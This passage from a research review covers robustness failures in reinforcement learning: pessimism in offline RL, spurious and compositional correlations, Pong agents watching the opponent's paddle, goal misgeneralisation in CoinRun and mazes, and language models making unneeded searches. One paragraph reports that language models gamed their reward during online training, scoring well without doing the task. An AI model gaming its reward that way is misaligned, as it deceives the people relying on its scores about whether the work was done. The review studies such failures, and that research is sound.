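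*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that reliable uncertainty estimates often require many networks, which increases memory and computing needs. It adds that uncertainty can persist even in a large dataset if the behaviour policy was biased towards certain actions. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still penalises disagreement among critics but aims to compute it more efficiently.

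Even an accurate penalty may be the wrong choice if the agent can learn from its actions after deployment. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) treats the unknown environment as a random variable and defines the best policy as the one with the highest average return over the environments that fit the data. It shows that a pessimistic policy that does not use its history can do arbitrarily badly by this standard.

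*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example with two levers. The log contains only pulls of the first lever, which gives a reward half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent always pulls the first lever. Without one, the paper's agent briefly tries the second lever after deployment and then settles on whichever seems better. It wastes a few pulls out of 100 if the second lever is worse, but gains on most of the remaining pulls if it is better. Trying the second lever is an advantage only if the agent can accept some losses while it experiments, so the example has little bearing on a decision that someone makes once, like the choice between ten actions.

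For larger tasks, Ni and colleagues trained 100 networks to predict rewards and next states, then trained an agent with memory on experience simulated by the networks. The agent averaged 80.1 on twelve D4RL datasets of walking and running robots, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. On the AntMaze datasets, in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best pessimistic method that also learns a model of the environment. It was among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage.

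They also added an uncertainty penalty to their own method and varied its weight. The table gives the average scores, excluding a few datasets on which the method scored zero.

| Datasets | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit object handling (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
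| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties usually lowered the scores, but the researchers had tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty, which gave it an advantage. The averages also don't show the large differences between datasets. On one medium-quality Hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

Overestimation can still do harm, despite their agent's success. The agent controls it by simulating far ahead, often for 64 to 512 steps, before relying on its own estimate of later value. Discounting then shrinks any error in that estimate. With γ = 0.99, for example, an error 256 steps ahead shrinks to about 8% of its size. When they made the agent stop simulating earlier, at a lower level of uncertainty, it severely overestimated its values and scored close to zero on 16 datasets.

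Pessimism can also cause trouble if a policy continues to learn online after offline training. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a penalty needs careful tuning and may restrict later exploration, so it trains a set of policies with different levels of pessimism. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training of language models for reasoning increased reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) during later online learning. It attributes this to inputs unlike the training data. Both the reward and the uncertainty estimate in that experiment came from the same three models, so a mistake that all three shared could raise the reward without raising the estimated uncertainty.

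## What happens when separate parts of the state vary together in training?

An agent can accurately estimate the value of every familiar situation and still fail when familiar features appear in a new combination. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a self-driving car trains on roads where human activity makes traffic heavy by day and light at night. Brightness and traffic therefore correlate, although neither causes the other. The car's policy may use brightness as a sign of traffic and then fail when a special event fills the roads at night.

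In an invented example, the right speed is 100 km/h on an empty road and 40 km/h in heavy traffic, and training contains only busy days and quiet nights. If traffic and daylight are each coded as 0 or 1, all three rules below give the right speed in every training case.

| Speed rule | Busy day | Quiet night | Busy night | Quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 − 60 × traffic | 40 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
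| 100 − 60 × daylight | 40 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| 100 − 30 × traffic − 30 × daylight | 40 | 100 | 70 | 70 |

Under the second rule, the agent drives into heavy traffic at 100 km/h. The third rule uses the right feature but gives it only half the weight it needs, so the agent drives too fast on a busy night and too slowly on a quiet day. Training on more busy days and quiet nights would not help the agent choose between the rules.

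### A hidden variable behind several features

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Ding and colleagues add a hidden variable c and call the result a state-confounded Markov decision process. At each step the environment draws c_t from a distribution P^c, and each part i of the next state depends on it:

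c_t ~ P^c

s^i_(t+1) ~ P^i(· | s_t, a_t, c_t)

Parts of the state that depend on the same hidden variable c_t can vary together without affecting each other. The reward depends only on the state and the action. In the doctors' log, the hidden variable influenced which drug a patient received. Here it links parts of the state, and the agent chooses its own actions without seeing it.

If P^c never changed, the agent could simply average over c and treat the problem as an ordinary decision process. The robust version assumes that P^c may change after training, up to a distance σ. It judges a policy π by its worst expected return within that limit:

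V(π) = min E_P[return of π], over all P with distance(P, P^c) ≤ σ

Earlier robust methods also prepare for the worst case, but they apply the uncertainty directly to the next state, regardless of what might cause the change. In practice, this often means training with small random changes to the state. A busy night has much more traffic than a quiet night but the same brightness. Noise strong enough to produce that difference, if applied equally to every input, would also move the car off the road or put other cars on top of it, while weaker noise would never produce a busy night.

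### A case that ordinary robustness cannot handle

Ding and colleagues use an environment with a two-bit state to prove that this difference can matter. The agent starts at [0, 0]. The hidden variable then sets the first bit, and the agent's first action sets the second. Both bits stay fixed for the rest of the episode, and the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step where they match. In training the hidden variable is always 0, so the best action is 0.

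An ordinary robust learner assumes that, with some probability, the next state will be the worst possible one regardless of its action. This lowers the value of both actions, but action 0 remains better unless that probability is 1. A learner that assumes a change in the hidden variable also considers that action 1 would be the right choice if the hidden value were 1. If 1 could become more likely than 0, the learner gets the best worst-case return by choosing each action with equal probability. The expected returns for a nine-step episode are as follows.

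| First action | Hidden bit always 0 | Hidden bit always 1 | Hidden bit 1 in three-quarters of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Coin toss | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In their theorem, Ding and colleagues claim that the coin-tossing policy's worst case is better by at least T/8 over an episode of T steps, for any limit σ above one half. But their calculation uses a hidden bit that equals 1 with probability 0.75, which requires σ to be at least 0.75. With σ = 0.6, the gap in this construction is only 0.1(T − 1), which is less than T/8.

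The robust policy also loses almost half its return if nothing changes. The two bits do not correlate in training because the first never varies. The theorem therefore concerns a hidden variable taking a new value, which may break a correlation.

### Eight tasks with a broken correlation

Ding and colleagues built four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks to test the problem. They trained each agent in a nominal environment, where two features vary together, and tested it in a shifted environment, where the relationship changes. The plain agent uses soft actor-critic, a standard method that learns a policy and its action values from the agent's own experience. The table gives average rewards in the shifted environments, scaled so that the plain agent scores 1.00 in each nominal environment.

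| Task | Nominal environment | Shifted environment | Plain agent | Ding and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distraction** | | | | |
| Brightness | Many cars by day, none in the evening | The reverse | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| CarType | Trucks slow, motorcycles fast | The reverse | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Lift | Green cube on the left, red cube on the right | The reverse | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | The slant of a dirty patch indicates the side a cube is on | The reverse | 0.16 | 0.85 |
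| **Composition** | | | | |
| Behavior | The other car always accelerates | It always slows down to block the agent | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | Pedestrian crosses only on green | Pedestrian crosses on red | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Stack | Cube and plate on the same side | Cube and plate on opposite sides | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Door | Low handle on a near door, high handle on a far one | The reverse | 0.08 | 0.61 |

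The plain agent averages 0.48 on the distraction tasks and 0.32 on the composition tasks, but results for the two types overlap. Crossing, a composition task, has the smallest drop, and Wipe has one of the largest.

Agents trained with noise did worse on average than the plain agent across the eight shifted tasks, scoring 0.31 with Gaussian noise and 0.32 with uniform noise, compared with 0.40. On Crossing, the Gaussian agent scored 0.47 and the plain agent 0.81. Part of that difference existed before the shift, since the Gaussian agent scored only 0.78 in the nominal environment.

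The comparison is clearer on Lift, where training with noise protected the agent against that noise but made it more vulnerable to a swap of the cube colours. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the test environment, the plain agent scored 0.77 and an agent trained with Gaussian noise of that size scored 0.96. When they swapped the colours, the plain agent scored 0.58 and the noise-trained agent 0.31. A more targeted method, ATLA, trains against a learned adversary that alters the state within set limits. Its average score was 0.39, about the same as the plain agent's, though it did better on Wipe and Door.

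Some of the tasks fit Ding and colleagues' own definition of a spurious correlation poorly, because it rules out a direct causal link. A traffic light affects when pedestrians cross, and a vehicle's type affects its speed. These correlations are causal but unreliable, which is closer to Arjovsky and colleagues' definition, based on whether a relationship will continue to hold. In the Behavior task, the other car accelerates in every training episode, so an agent that fails when the car slows down may never have learned how to respond to a slow car, whatever features it relies on.

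### Why sparsity helps with one type and not the other

Ding and colleagues also trained plain agents with a sparsity penalty, which adds α|W|₁ to the training loss. W holds the weights in the first layer of the policy and value networks, and |W|₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The penalty encourages the networks to ignore unnecessary inputs. It improved performance under distraction shifts but not under composition shifts.

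In Lift, the arm has to reach the cube's position, and the cube's colour indicates at most which side of the table it is on. A policy that ignores colour can earn just as much reward in training and is unaffected when the colours swap sides. The training data are enough to learn such a policy because they already include cubes on both sides of the table.

In Stack, the arm needs the positions of both the cube and the plate, so the policy can't safely ignore either. A penalty might encourage it to infer the plate's side from the cube's. Even a policy that reads both positions correctly has to carry the cube across the table in the shifted task, which training never required. It needs experience of the missing combinations, or some way to work out what to do in them. Unlike a distraction failure, which can come from using too much of the state, a composition failure can occur even when the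 policy uses exactly the right parts.

A sparsity penalty also helps only if the relevant feature is predictive enough on its own. In the earlier ten-choice example, a penalty that allowed only one feature would keep the background colour, because it was right more often in training. This is less of a problem in the driving and robot tasks if the state records positions and speeds accurately, as it usually does in a simulator.

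### Creating the missing combinations

Ding and colleagues' own method creates artificial experience in which the correlation is broken. It doesn't need to know the hidden variable. For a chosen share of the training examples, it goes through these steps:

1. It picks one dimension i of the state s at random.
2. It searches a batch of other states for one that differs greatly in dimension i but is otherwise similar. The chosen state s_k has the largest value of (s^i − s_k^i)² / Σ_(j≠i) (s^j − s_k^j)².
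3. It copies that state's value of dimension i into s.
4. A learned model predicts the next state and the reward, because the recorded ones belong to the original state.
5. The policy trains on a mixture of real and altered examples.

Suppose the state consists of daylight, traffic and the car's speed, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method is changing the daylight in a quiet night, (0, 0.1, 0.5). The daytime state (1, 0.9, 0.5) has a ratio of 1/0.64, or about 1.6, and another daytime state, (1, 0.7, 0.5), has a ratio of about 2.8. A second quiet night, (0.05, 0.1, 0.4), has a ratio of only 0.25 because its daylight is almost the same. The method copies the daylight from the state with the highest ratio and produces (1, 0.1, 0.5), a quiet day that never occurred in training.

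The prediction model could bring the correlation back. If it had learned that daylight means heavy traffic, it might fill the road with cars at the next step. The model therefore contains a causal graph, a table of ones and zeros that determines which parts of the current state and action may influence each part of the next state and the reward. Training minimises the model's prediction error plus a penalty on the number of ones, which discourages unnecessary links. In Lift, the artificial data had mixed cube colours with or without the graph, but the cubes' positions were realistic only with it.

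Ding and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On the shifted Behavior task, the full method scored 1.02, compared with 0.51 without the graph and 0.41 without the prediction model. Without the swaps it still scored 0.66, far above the plain agent's 0.13, so training on the model's predictions accounted for much of the improvement there. Removing the same parts on Crossing lowered the score from 1.04 to between 0.87 and 0.96.

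The gains came with little loss of performance in the nominal environments, where the method averaged about 0.98. It worked well when 20% to 70% of the examples were altered. At 1% it behaved like the plain agent, and above 80% it did badly in both environments.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a swap can also break a real causal relationship. If a gripper is holding a cube and the method changes only the cube's height, the cube ends up floating in the air. They also tested only low-dimensional states, made up of 12 to 110 numbers. In a camera image, a single pixel does not represent a feature such as traffic or brightness, so swapping single values would make little sense. They suggest first using a model that separates an image into meaningful features.

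The benchmark suits the method unusually well because most of its shifted environments swap the values of two features, and the method trains on artificial swaps of that kind. The method had more trouble on Stack (0.77) and Door (0.61), where the agent needed both features, but it still did much better than the plain agent.

### When the goal varies with the state

The feature that varies with the rest of the state can also be the goal. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DSAP*, study agents that receive a goal g along with the state s. In their example, a robot learns to lift a cube and then has to lift an object of another shape. The shape z influences both what the robot sees and what the goal looks like, which gives the path

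s ← z → g → a

where a is the action. Wang and colleagues argue that this path creates confounding bias and causes the policy to fail on new goals. They cannot adjust for z directly, because the agent does not observe it and the goals in the test may be new. Instead, they learn a causal graph of how actions and parts of the state affect the next state, and use it as a proxy for the hidden variable. The graph goes into two networks, one that removes irrelevant parts of the state and one that chooses the action. Both average their outputs over several sampled graphs.

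Their explanation has a gap, because the agent receives the goal g, and knowing g blocks the path from s through z to a in the causal graph. Spencer and colleagues raise a similar objection, that there is no confounding when the learner observes all the variables that matter. The state and the goal can still vary together in training, so the agent may have little or no experience of some combinations. This is a composition correlation, and it can make the policy fail on those combinations without any confounding bias.

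Wang and colleagues prove that the filtered state contains every causal ancestor of the reward, meaning every variable that affects it directly or through others. The proof assumes that the method has found the correct graph, which requires the agent to observe all the state variables and the action at every step. A filter may therefore discard the cube's colour in Lift but must keep both the cube and the plate in Stack. This removes a distraction in Lift, but in Stack the policy can still meet combinations of cube and plate that it never saw in training. Wang and colleagues report much better generalisation than existing methods on several benchmarks, so the graph may help the policy in other ways, for instance by indicating which objects its actions can affect.

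### Watching the wrong paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, the agent and a computer opponent hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of more than 0.99 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle.

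This lets an agent estimate the ball's height closely from the paddle's. If the ball's height were spread evenly over 100 units, a correlation of 0.99 would give a typical error of about 4 units. A paddle 16 units tall would cover about 95% of such errors. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable signal.

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the habit in an agent that receives a list of objects and distances and chooses its moves with a decision tree. The tree showed that the agent relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then tested this agent, and ordinary neural-network agents that take the screen image as input, in a version where the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. Both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play.

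In a second version, called LazyEnemy, the opponent stays visible but moves differently (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*). Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's position in the game's memory with its previous value, so the paddle stays where it last hit the ball. The ball may still travel up or down on its way across the screen. Performance dropped in this version too.

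*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents trained against a ball-tracking opponent use its paddle as an additional sign of where the ball is, although Delfosse and colleagues call the problem previously unknown. Those agents often won with the full 21 points after about 6,000 training iterations, but the paper described them as unsuitable for playing against people, whose paddles would not follow the ball so reliably.

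Other researchers have explained the behaviour of Pong agents differently. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) measured which parts of the screen affected a strong agent's decisions. As the ball approached, little besides the agent's own paddle mattered, and the paper concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictable movements. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) attributes failures against a changed opponent to overfitting, in which the agent learns to exploit the old opponent's weaknesses instead of learning the game's essential skills.

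Making the opponent invisible helps to separate these explanations. The opponent moves as before, so an agent that had memorised its weaknesses or the usual path of the ball should still do fairly well. The collapse in performance suggests that the agents needed to see the paddle. This evidence is weaker for the neural networks, because a screen with a missing paddle is also an unfamiliar image and might disrupt them for other reasons. The decision tree provides more direct evidence, but only about one kind of agent.

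Pong does not fit neatly into either category of correlation. The ball's position makes the opponent's paddle move, so no hidden variable links the two. The ball is a visible common cause of the paddle's position and the agent's correct move. The agent doesn't need to see the opponent's paddle to reach the ball, but the paddle's position can help it decide where to aim its return.

Blüml and colleagues extended the test to other Atari games, using changes that should make each game easier or at least no harder. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a road, the altered version stops all the cars. About 130 people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes before playing both versions. They scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the neural-network agents, scored less than half as much on the altered version in 10 of the 15.

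These results show that the agents depended on details of the training games that people did not need, but they do not identify those details or establish that a correlation was responsible in every game. An agent that has only seen moving cars may respond badly to parked ones because its network has never processed such a screen. People also have a lifetime of experience with stationary objects.

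### Choosing which inputs to remove

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the Pong agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects. The new agent could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. It won points with steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach, so it did not need to see the opponent. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* notes that an agent built around objects does not automatically avoid the problem, because the ball and the paddle correlate just as strongly in a list of objects as on the screen. In this case, a person had to decide which object to remove.

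The pole-balancing experiment in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* also depended on people knowing which of the twelve inputs were causal. The researchers repeated it with a longer and a heavier pole.

| Pole | Inputs | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Physical measurements only | 487 | 487 |
| Longer | All twelve | 460 | 23 |
| Heavier | Physical measurements only | 346 | 347 |
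| Heavier | All twelve | 490 | 14 |

With the heavier pole, the agent with all twelve inputs did much better in training than the other agent. Someone who compared only training scores would have kept the misleading inputs. The other agent's scores were almost guaranteed to stay stable, because the test changed only inputs that it never received.

A network could instead learn what to ignore. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) point out that many methods use one network to hide irrelevant parts of an image and another to choose the action. If an unfamiliar background causes the first network to hide the wrong parts, the policy fails even if it would have handled the correct parts well.

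Their method builds the selection into an attention network, which divides the image into patches and calculates how much each patch should influence the others. For every pair of patches, the network decides whether to keep or cut the connection. In the first layer, this decision depends only on the two patches concerned, so a change elsewhere in the image does not affect it. Later layers combine information from more patches, but only through the connections that remain. If A is the number of open paths through the whole network and μ is the largest possible number, training adds the penalty

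(α − A/μ)²

where α is the share of paths the designer wants to keep, usually 5%. The network can keep different connections in different states, which a fixed list of inputs cannot do.

Horsch and colleagues tested the method on Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels that vary in layout and background. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game and tested them on 100 others. The method generalised significantly better than a standard policy and a policy with a separate masking network. The improvement was large in Dodgeball, where the right move usually depends on a few nearby objects. Horsch and colleagues expect less benefit in maze-like games, where the agent has to consider most of the image to find its way.

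The penalty limits how many connections the network uses, but the training reward still determines which ones it keeps. New backgrounds are an easy test for this method because the background is a poor guide to the right move even in training. In Pong, the opponent's paddle is an excellent guide, so a sparse network might rely on the paddle and ignore the ball, as Delfosse and colleagues' decision tree did.

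## When does a policy follow a cue that merely accompanied reward?

In Pong, the opponent's paddle tracked the ball closely but not perfectly. A cue can also accompany the reward in every training episode, so that an agent gets as much reward by following the cue as by doing the task. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past stationary and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and the only reward is for collecting the coin. The levels are generated by a program and vary widely, but the coin is always at the end.

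Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and got to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent collected the coin in 59.1% of them, but a policy that just moved right and jumped at random collected it in 55.5%, because the coin often lay in its path. They suggest that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and not get stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Langosco and colleagues' agents may still have been influenced somewhat by the coin, since they missed it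 less often than a policy that could not see it would have.

### Why the reward does not settle the goal

Suppose an agent is rewarded for collecting a coin that lies at the end of every training level. Any policy would earn the same return if the reward were for reaching the end instead, so more training on such levels gives the agent no reason to prefer one goal over the other. What it learns depends on which behaviour its network and training method pick up more easily, and it can learn to move right without learning to recognise a coin. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal if that goal involves simpler features than the real one or gives more frequent feedback.

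A few training levels that separate the coin from the end of the level can be enough to change what an agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents ran past it much less often in the test. Heading for the end and heading for the coin differed very little in training performance. If an agent that always heads for the end finds the coin by luck in about 55% of the randomised levels, and in all the others, it succeeds in 0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 55% = 99.1% of training levels. In the earlier ten-choice example, more than a ninth of the training cases had to separate the two features before the causal one became the better guide, because the causal feature was noisy. But the coin always brings the reward, so every level that separates it from the end favours the coin.

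The amount of training variation an agent needs differs between tasks. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a CoinRun level learned to collect coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found a more persistent reliance on location in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner in training, the mouse later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a larger region around the corner helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. It may have done so because heading for the corner always brought it close to the cheese in training.

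Armstrong and colleagues partly tested whether the training levels lacked only the information needed to choose between two goals. Their method compared the training levels with images from 50 levels where the coin had moved, without using any rewards from the new levels. It produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person then picked the right one by choosing between two pictures. An agent trained on the chosen reward collected the coin in 71.7% of the test levels, and one trained on the average of the two candidates did so in 65.4%. However, the first agent also practised for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, unlike the standard agent, so the choice of reward may not explain the whole improvement. The method is proprietary, and the paper comes partly from Aligned AI, the company that promotes it.

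### A wrong goal or a lack of skill?

An agent that runs past the coin and an agent that falls into the first pit both get no reward. Langosco and colleagues call running past the coin goal misgeneralisation, because the agent remains competent but seems to pursue a different goal. They call falling into the pit a failure of capability generalisation. Goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can reach harmful states that an incompetent one probably never would.

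To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the path an agent takes:

- **Agent:** the path comes from something that heads for a goal. Its probability is an average over many possible goals.
- **Device:** the path comes from a fixed rule that chooses each move from what is directly in front. Its probability is an average over many such rules.

Goal misgeneralisation means that the reward is low in the test and the path is more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. Langosco and colleagues tried this definition on paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led straight to the goal's old position or to its actual position each had a probability of over 99.9% of coming from an agent. For a path that wandered at random until it met a familiar route, the probability was about 7%. This checks that the definition works as intended, but the researchers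 generated the paths themselves, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

It can also be hard to identify a single wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained each policy together with a critic, a network that estimates the return. In 950 images from CoinRun, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin made no significant difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the policy went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to expect a reward beside a wall. Anyone inferring the agent's goal from the critic's estimates alone would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

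In another of their experiments, the misleading cue was a real cause of reward. An agent was rewarded for opening chests, and each key it collected could open one chest. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, and sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory. The link between keys and reward fits the definition by Arjovsky and colleagues because it stopped holding for the spare keys, although it was not spurious in the strict sense.

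### Which cue wins?

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape. Either choice was consistent with the training reward, so going to the gem was a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices systematically. Their agents moved through small random mazes and received a reward for reaching an object with a particular colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They trained 12 agents on one object each, and 96 on one object and then another. They trained another 190 agents with a distractor, an object that brought no reward, in some of the mazes.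 They then had each agent choose between two objects, with 100 trials for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. These objects included a colour and two shapes that had never been a goal.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of each agent's pairs to give every object a score, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training had not required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, so this result suggests that the agents had general preferences and were not simply confused by the new mazes.

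Shape usually had more influence than colour. The cross was the most salient feature, meaning it influenced later choices the most when it was part of the goal. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the least salient. However, the agent's preference depended on which shape and colour were combined. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds.

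Brown and Young link the importance of shape to a known tendency of convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. But the agent that preferred the yellow gem also had a convolutional network, so this tendency cannot be the whole explanation. An agent's preference probably also depends on how easily its network can distinguish the particular colours and shapes.

Earlier training also affected an agent's later preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds to objects without these features. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Psychologists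 call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

Brown and Young developed a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. It gives each object a value V, which is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. If objects a and b are in the maze, the probability that the agent reaches a first is

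P(a) = e^V(a) / (1 + e^V(a) + e^V(b))

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Training on a goal g, without a distractor, raises its value towards a fixed level 1/τ. If training continues until it reaches that level, the value of any other object x changes by

ΔV(x) = (1/τ − V(g)) × K(x, g) / K(g, g)

Here V(g) is the goal's value before this stage of training, and K measures how strongly training on one object affects another. K is larger for salient features. For example, the fitted number is 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond. The first factor explains the blocking effect, because an agent that already values the goal for a familiar feature has less left to learn.

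The table applies this formula to their fitted numbers, with τ = 0.698. To keep the calculation simple, all values start at zero.

| Training | Value of red | Value of a cross | Value of a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

In the second stage of the last row, red already provides much of the goal's value, so the cross gets little more than a third of the value it would have had alone. The diamond keeps almost all its value because the second stage contains no diamonds, so it provides no evidence that going to one is a waste of time.

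The model correctly predicted the more popular object in about 88% of pairs. The average error in its predicted probabilities was 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that ignored the first stage of training and 0.368 for random guessing. But a version that included both stages and ignored their order did almost as well, with an error of 0.153. These results are good evidence that earlier training matters, but weaker evidence for the model's account of how one stage affects the next. The study also used only one kind of network, one training method and one run per agent, all in simple mazes.

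### Unneeded searches by language models

A language model already associates many words before reinforcement learning begins, which may give some cues an advantage. The experiment by Yang and colleagues, with 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, supports this. They tested the web-index tag and the answer-format instruction described earlier, a tag with the word "reference", and three cues that suggest programming: a header from a Python notebook, a tag with the word "code", and the opening line of a Python script. Each agent trained with one cue, which accompanied either all the factual questions or all the mathematics problems.

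The researchers then added the cue to questions of the other kind and measured how much more often the agent used the wrong tool. The table gives the increase in percentage points on two test sets, the first from the same source as the training questions and the second from a different source.

| Cue | Cue on factual questions in training: extra searches on mathematics | Cue on mathematics in training: extra Python calls on factual questions |
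|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 19.9 and 39.2 | −1.2 and 2.2 |
| Reference tag | 7.7 and 20.1 | −0.3 and 1.2 |
| Answer-format instruction | 21.7 and 9.5 | −0.3 and −0.6 |
| Notebook header | 3.5 and 0.5 | −0.3 and −0.3 |
| Code tag | 0.1 and 0.0 | 0.7 and 3.8 |
| Script line | 0.4 and 0.3 | 5.2 and 4.6 |

Only the three search-related cues on factual questions had a large effect. The script line seems to have had a small effect on Python calls, but it raised them by similar amounts (4.1 and 5.3 points) in an agent trained without any cue.

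Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent learns to use a tool in response to an accompanying cue only if it has learned to use that tool well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between about 45% and 50%. Reinforcement learning makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. As the agent learned to answer factual questions by searching, it could also learn to search in response to a tag that accompanied those questions. It improved little at mathematics, so it formed no new habit there that a cue could trigger.

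However, skill with a tool was not enough on its own, because programming cues on factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points. Yang and colleagues attribute this to these cues being unrelated in meaning to searching. On this account, cues related to a tool have an advantage, as the salient cross did in Brown and Young's mazes, though here the advantage probably comes from the text the model learned from before this training. Their explanation fits the results, but the experiment included only one well-learned tool and one poorly learned tool, so it cannot rule out other differences between searching and programming.

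The reward did little to discourage unneeded searches because it depended only on the final answer. Yang and colleagues write the chance of a correct answer to question x as

P(correct | x) = Σ_T π(T | x) P(correct | x, T)

where π(T | x) is the probability that the agent uses tool T. If an agent solves a problem 80% of the time whether or not it searches first, it gets an average reward of 0.8 with no searches, with searches on half the problems or with searches on all of them. As with the school problems described earlier, accuracy did not reveal the habit on the harder mathematics problems. The web-index tag raised the search rate there from 2.7% to 22.6%, while accuracy was 54.0% without the tag and 53.4% with it.

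The answer-format instruction also lowered accuracy on the harder problems, from 57.4% to 48.8%, but part of this drop may come from the instruction itself. An agent trained without the instruction also did worse when given it, dropping from 56.4% to 51.2%.

Yang and colleagues also varied how consistently the instruction accompanied factual questions in training.

| Share of cued questions that were factual | Extra searches, harder problems | Extra searches, school problems |
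|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, but here the habit persisted even when 20% of the cued questions were mathematics problems. This may be because an agent that runs past a coin loses the reward, whereas one that searches unnecessarily and then answers correctly loses none. The sharp change between 70% and 80% may not be typical, since it comes from one cue and one training run at each percentage.

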